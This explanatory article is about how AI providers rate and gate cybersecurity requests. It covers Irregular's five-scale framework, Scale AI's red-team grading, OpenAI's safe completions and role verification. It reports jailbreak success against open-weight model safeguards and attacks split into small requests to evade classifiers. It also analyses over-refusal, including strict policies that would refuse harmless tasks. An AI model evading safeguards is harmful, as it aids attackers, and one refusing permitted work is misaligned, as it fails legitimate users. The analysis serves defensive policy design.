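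These models also refuse very few requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI's testers also found that safeguards rarely hindered their work with the open-weight models they tried.

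Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla alone used it to find and patch 271 in Firefox, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

But finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows an attacker which part of the program was vulnerable. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. So when defenders find flaws faster, attackers can get more fixes to study, unless updates also reach users faster.

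Some products, such as the older versions of the TL-WR841N router, will never get a fix, so their owners can use the delay only to replace them or reduce their exposure. The delay also does little for defenders outside the tiers, who have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, as attackers do.

Some critics conclude that restricting models is wasted effort. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that governments could no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. The column followed a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Lawfare's version calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to put more of their effort into strengthening their own and private systems.

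Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert had earlier written that an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because it would have sped up existing trends and not caused a disaster. He reconsidered after "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, and grew nervous about the claim, but largely kept to it.

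Delaying attackers' access to an ability by several months is worthwhile if defenders use the time, even though the critics are probably right that no provider can keep it from attackers permanently. Each stronger closed model starts a new delay. In October the best closed models were 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3, so restricting them still kept some abilities from attackers.

Once open-weight models have an ability, such as writing a particular kind of exploit, restricting it in the assistant protects fewer people, because the harm in the earlier formula is only what the assistant adds. Defenders also benefit less from the assistant's help, since they can download the same model. But their benefit doesn't always fall as much as the harm does, because some employers forbid downloading the model and some small teams can't run one that large.

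Providers could therefore move such tasks into lower tiers as open-weight models catch up, starting with exploit validation for independent researchers. They would need evidence for each task, because an overall score can hide large differences, and an open-weight model that succeeds one time in ten is not an equal substitute for a closed one that succeeds nine times in ten. They should also expect some attackers to be too lazy or unskilled to set up their own model, although Google's researchers report that criminals break into company servers to run AI models there.

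## Judging the request by its technical content

A provider needs a way to rate tasks to decide which to open to everyone and which to keep for verified users. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues at the AI security company Irregular proposed a framework that rates a request on five scales and leaves out what users say about who they are or what they intend. An attacker can easily lie about his purpose, but he would find it harder to get a working exploit without asking for one.

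Security and AI safety experts developed the scales by trial and error. They wrote example requests, from harmless to clearly malicious, and rated them on draft scales. They then looked for requests with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently, and revised the scales until they found no more obvious cases. Linder and colleagues present the result as organised expert judgment, not as an objective measurement.

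### The five scales

| Scale | What the rating estimates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of a whole attack the assistant would carry out if it complied fully | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert; apprentice (1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (over 10 years) |
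| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make this request or a very similar one | Extremely rare; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

The contribution rating depends on how much work the attacker still has to do. In the earlier codebase example, the contribution is minimal for the scan alone, meaningful if an exploit is added, and full or nearly full if the help also includes finding and attacking targets. When an answer could serve several kinds of attack, the experts rate its contribution to the one it would help most.

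Offensive risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The experts consider how far and how fast the harm could spread, whether the victim could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice in time. Suggesting tighter access rules for a company's cloud account has negligible risk. Tampering with a hospital's backup power has the highest risk because people could die.

Technical complexity is a property of the answer, not of the person asking. A basic answer probably adds little to what a web search would provide, while an expert-level answer could give a novice attacker new abilities. It could do the same for a novice defender, so greater complexity can increase both the potential harm and the potential benefit of answering.

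Help with carrying out an attack can also be useful to defenders, who attack their own systems to test them. How common a type of request is mostly shows how many honest users a refusal would affect. Rarity is only a weak sign of bad intentions, because attackers often ask for unusual things, but many legitimate jobs come up only once a year.

These ratings fit fairly well into the earlier rule, which compares the odds that the user is an attacker with the ratio of benefit to harm. Contribution, complexity and risk help to estimate the harm, and defensive benefit covers part of the benefit. The odds are harder to estimate because they depend on how often attackers and honest users each make the request. The framework has no scale for the frequency of attackers' requests, though Linder and colleagues suggest adding one.

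### From ratings to a decision

A provider can turn the ratings into a decision with a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer or a refusal. The strictest of the three trees in the paper uses only two scales:

1. Is the offensive risk low or negligible? If not, refuse.
2. Is the defensive benefit at least moderate? If not, refuse.
3. Otherwise, answer.

Linder and colleagues say that this policy is certain to be too restrictive, and their examples confirm it. In one, a user asks the assistant to review a company's domain name settings and suggest protections against forged web addresses and emails. The experts judged that answering would contribute almost nothing to an attack and have significant defensive benefit. But they also rated the risk as medium, so an assistant following the strict policy would refuse.

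The policy also needs a step before the tree to separate security requests from all others. The experts give converting a folder of images from JPG to PNG as an example of negligible defensive benefit, because it has almost nothing to do with security. An assistant that applied the strict policy to every request would refuse to convert the images.

The strict policy's threshold isn't entirely clear. Linder and colleagues' stated rule would allow a request with low risk and moderate benefit, but their table of example decisions lists such a request as refused. Either the table contains a mistake or they meant the rule to require significant benefit.

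The other two trees use all five scales. The paper rates two requests that differ only in how common they are among legitimate users. Both make a meaningful contribution to an attack, with medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit. The more permissive tree allows both, while the less permissive one allows the quite common request and refuses the quite uncommon one. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three trees, because the right limits depend on how much risk an organisation will accept.

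### Two requests that look the same

Linder and colleagues borrow a pair of near-identical requests from an earlier paper by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda. Both ask for a guide to making software start automatically, with a script to set it up, one on a Cisco Meraki network device and the other on a Windows computer. An administrator might want this for a backup program, and an attacker might want it so that malware survives a restart.

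Three established ways of classifying attacks, including MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, put both requests in the same category, but Irregular rates them differently on three of the five scales.

| Scale | Cisco Meraki | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Risk | Medium | Low |
| Complexity | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

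Many people have ordinary reasons to start a program automatically on Windows, the task takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably notice an attacker doing it. Fewer people have a legitimate reason to do it on the Cisco device, and an answer would help an attacker more there because the task takes more expertise and detection is weaker.

The strict policy does not use this distinction. The assistant would refuse both requests because they have negligible defensive benefit. A provider that wanted to treat them differently would need a tree that uses the other scales.

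The Windows rating also shows that the benefit scale is too narrow. A backup program that starts by itself is useful to an administrator even if it does little for security. Linder and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they say the Windows request has meaningful defensive relevance, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of negligible. A fairer scale would count any legitimate benefit.

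### Problems with the ratings

Experts don't always agree on a rating. Irregular's experts disagreed about whether an apprentice or only a practitioner could extract data from a Windows file that stores an organisation's account credentials. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about contribution, but they call the frequency ratings highly subjective because each expert relies on experience from their own workplaces. They recommend combining several experts' ratings and using real data where possible. They don't report an agreement rate, which matters because a difference of one level can change the decision. Under the strict policy, for example, a request that might be approved at low risk is always refused at medium risk.

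Whether a request stands alone or is part of a larger job can also affect its ratings. In one example, the user asks the assistant to set up an intrusion detection system and exempt certain addresses from its alerts. The experts rated the contribution as almost none and the risk as low. When a user asks only for a similar exemption on an existing monitoring system, they rated the contribution as minimal and the risk as medium. Both requests had moderate defensive benefit. Under these ratings, the stated strict rule allows the exemption as part of the larger job but refuses it on its own, although an attacker could use either exemption to hide.

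The shorter request also mentions moving data outside business hours without setting off alerts. This may have raised the risk rating, although it is partly a statement of purpose. It is difficult to ignore users' intent when it is part of the task they describe.

For now, people have to assign the ratings. An assistant with millions of users would need a classifier instead, a problem Linder and colleagues leave unsolved. They suggest training one on experts' ratings, but the classifier would also learn from the experts' disagreements, and attackers would look for wordings that get a lower rating.

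A classifier that rated every request correctly could still miss an attack that someone had split into small tasks, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Linder and colleagues therefore call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining it with controls that assess multiple requests together.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation and gave the systems that monitor high-risk users more context. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks split across requests this catches. Such checks depend on knowing that the requests come from the same person, so even a provider that judges requests by content needs to know enough about who is asking to connect one request with the next. That is much harder when an attacker spreads the work over several accounts.

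### What Scale AI does when it tests models

No test of Irregular's framework appears to have been published, and no AI company appears to have announced that it uses the framework. The closest later practice is at Scale AI, where testers try to get unreleased models to help with attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how they grade the results.

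Graders score the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make a request look worse than it was. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by considering what the user would still have to supply. This second score is close to Irregular's contribution scale, but it measures the answer the model gave rather than the one it would have given if it had complied fully.

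Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool. They give no credit for a claim to be a penetration tester, and they count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

Judging a request by its technical content removes the user's claimed job from the decision, but often still relies on the user's claim about who owns the system. Graders treat a working scanner as a medium-level problem if the request was about the user's own code, but as a critical one if it mentioned a specific target. An attacker can falsely claim to own the code as easily as he can claim to be a penetration tester.

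### Partial answers

Irregular's example policies end in either an answer or a refusal, but an assistant can also answer part of a request. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method called safe completion, which it introduced with GPT-5 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025).

OpenAI trained o3, an earlier model, to either comply or refuse, and tests showed a weakness in this approach. o3 answered in full when a user asked for technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance and the request looked like an engineering calculation. It refused when the user asked for the same details but began by asking how to light the compound. When GPT-5 was given the engineering version, it withheld the figures but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

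The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, it generates answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 1, a serious violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked and offering useful alternatives. The following example uses invented scores to show how the reward might work for a request to write an exploit.

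| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An explanation with some details an attacker could use | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An explanation of the flaw and a way to check the fix | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied together, a seriously unsafe answer scores zero no matter how helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores low, so training pushes the model toward the most useful answer that stays within the policy.

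OpenAI also changed its policy, which had classified requests by whether they sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving a detailed procedure or fixing an attacker's mistakes. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if the user clearly says he wants to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information. Unlike Irregular's experts, OpenAI's models take stated harmful intentions into account.

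Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics. The version trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Outside reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%, with similar safety scores.

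This is good evidence for partial answers in general, but weaker evidence for security work. The published results combine cybersecurity with other kinds of wrongdoing, and the reviewers were people with a good record on office tasks rather than security specialists. The automatic graders also gave 3 out of 4 to an answer that offers concrete alternatives, so a developer who needs an exploit and gets a version checker could count as fairly well served.

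OpenAI still uses the method. For example, when GPT-5.5 declined to write the React exploit for an ordinary account, it offered to write detection rules and log searches for signs of an attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. At launch, ordinary users could get help with secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

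*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that makes refusals more useful without changing which requests are refused. The firmware developer would get an explanation and some alternatives, but the method doesn't aim to give her more of what she asked for.

Partial answers are most useful when the assistant says what it has left out, so that the user knows to look elsewhere. They also need to be consistent, so that someone planning a week of testing can rely on them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints from security professionals that the same request can get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days, even after verification.

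### Combining the role with the content

A provider can rate the request's technical content first and then let a verified role decide which policy applies, as Linder and colleagues suggest for future work. An exploit gets the same ratings whoever asks for it, but a verified user has a more permissive limit.

Suppose experts decide that an exploit for the TL-WR841N contributes meaningfully to an attack, with medium risk, practitioner-level complexity and moderate defensive benefit, and that honest users quite rarely ask for one. The most permissive of the three example policies allows an answer to such a request, and the other two don't. The provider could apply one of the stricter policies to ordinary accounts and the permissive one to verified accounts.

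GPT-6 Astra also refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A provider can therefore respond to evidence against a user without letting a job title count in the user's favour.

The table below is an illustration of how this could work for the router flaw. It doesn't describe any company's rules.

| User | Am I affected, and how do I fix it? | How does the flaw work? | Write a working exploit |
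|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Where to find the hardware version, and whether to update or replace the router | The router gives its password to people it hasn't checked | No exploit by default; offers help checking whether the router is safe |
| Analyst | Which staff have affected routers, and which settings to check | How attackers have used the flaw, and what traces they leave | No exploit by default; offers detection rules. Exploit available with a suitable verified role |
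| Developer | Whether her own firmware has the same mistake, and how to correct it | Where the web server should check the user and why it doesn't | No exploit by default; offers a code review and tests for the login check. Exploit available with a suitable verified role |
| Trainer | A short exercise in finding and reading the advisory | A diagram and a case study for the class | No exploit by default; offers a simulated demonstration. Exploit available with a suitable verified role |

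In the columns about fixing and understanding the flaw, a user's stated role changes only how the information is presented. A consumer who wants the developer's explanation can get it by asking, without claiming to be a developer.

In the exploit column, a verified role can give the user access to the exploit, but a declared role can only affect which alternative the assistant offers. The consumer's row doesn't mention a verified role because being a consumer is not a reason to need an exploit. If she also does security research, she can apply for access on that basis.

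The columns aren't always this easy to separate, as the earlier fixed-password example showed. In such a case, the assistant should move the password into the last column and still explain the rest. Running the exploit on someone's router is a further step, and the ratings can't show whether the owner has agreed. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their scales can rate helping a user with a task the same as doing it for them, and they suggest treating the two separately.

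### When a defender needs the exploit

Many defenders would object that this division restricts an essential part of their work. InternetUA reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, considers it almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. Without the exploit, the developer has an explanation and a fix but doesn't know whether the problem is real or whether the fix works.

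Attackers can use other models. In September, Oathout and colleagues tested six models with 1,849 requests for help with attacks. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave a usable offensive answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two strictest for less than 1%. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, that increasingly restrictive frontier models slow down incident responders while attackers face no such limits.

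The help already available from open-weight models is a strong argument against restricting exploit help too tightly, but a weaker one for giving it to anyone who states a profession, since attackers can state one too. If open-weight models offer comparable help, the provider can relax the limit for everyone. Otherwise, accepting a job title would give attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

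An assistant can also do some of the testing without handing over an exploit. OpenAI's Codex Security, for example, checks suspected flaws in isolated environments and proposes patches for people to review. A provider could have such a tool report whether an attack succeeded but withhold the attack code. This carries some risk because attackers also want to know which flaws are real, but they would still have to write the exploit. The approach works better for software that the assistant can run than for a router on a developer's bench.

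That leaves defenders who need the exploit itself and can't get verified, such as an independent researcher whose report a manufacturer won't believe. Changing the content ratings could help some of them. None of Irregular's five scales records whether someone has already published a working exploit. Linder and colleagues use technical complexity as a rough guide to what people could find for themselves, but even a difficult exploit may be easy to find online. If the provider checked for published code before applying the limit, the assistant could help the researcher adapt an exploit that attackers already have, without knowing who she is.
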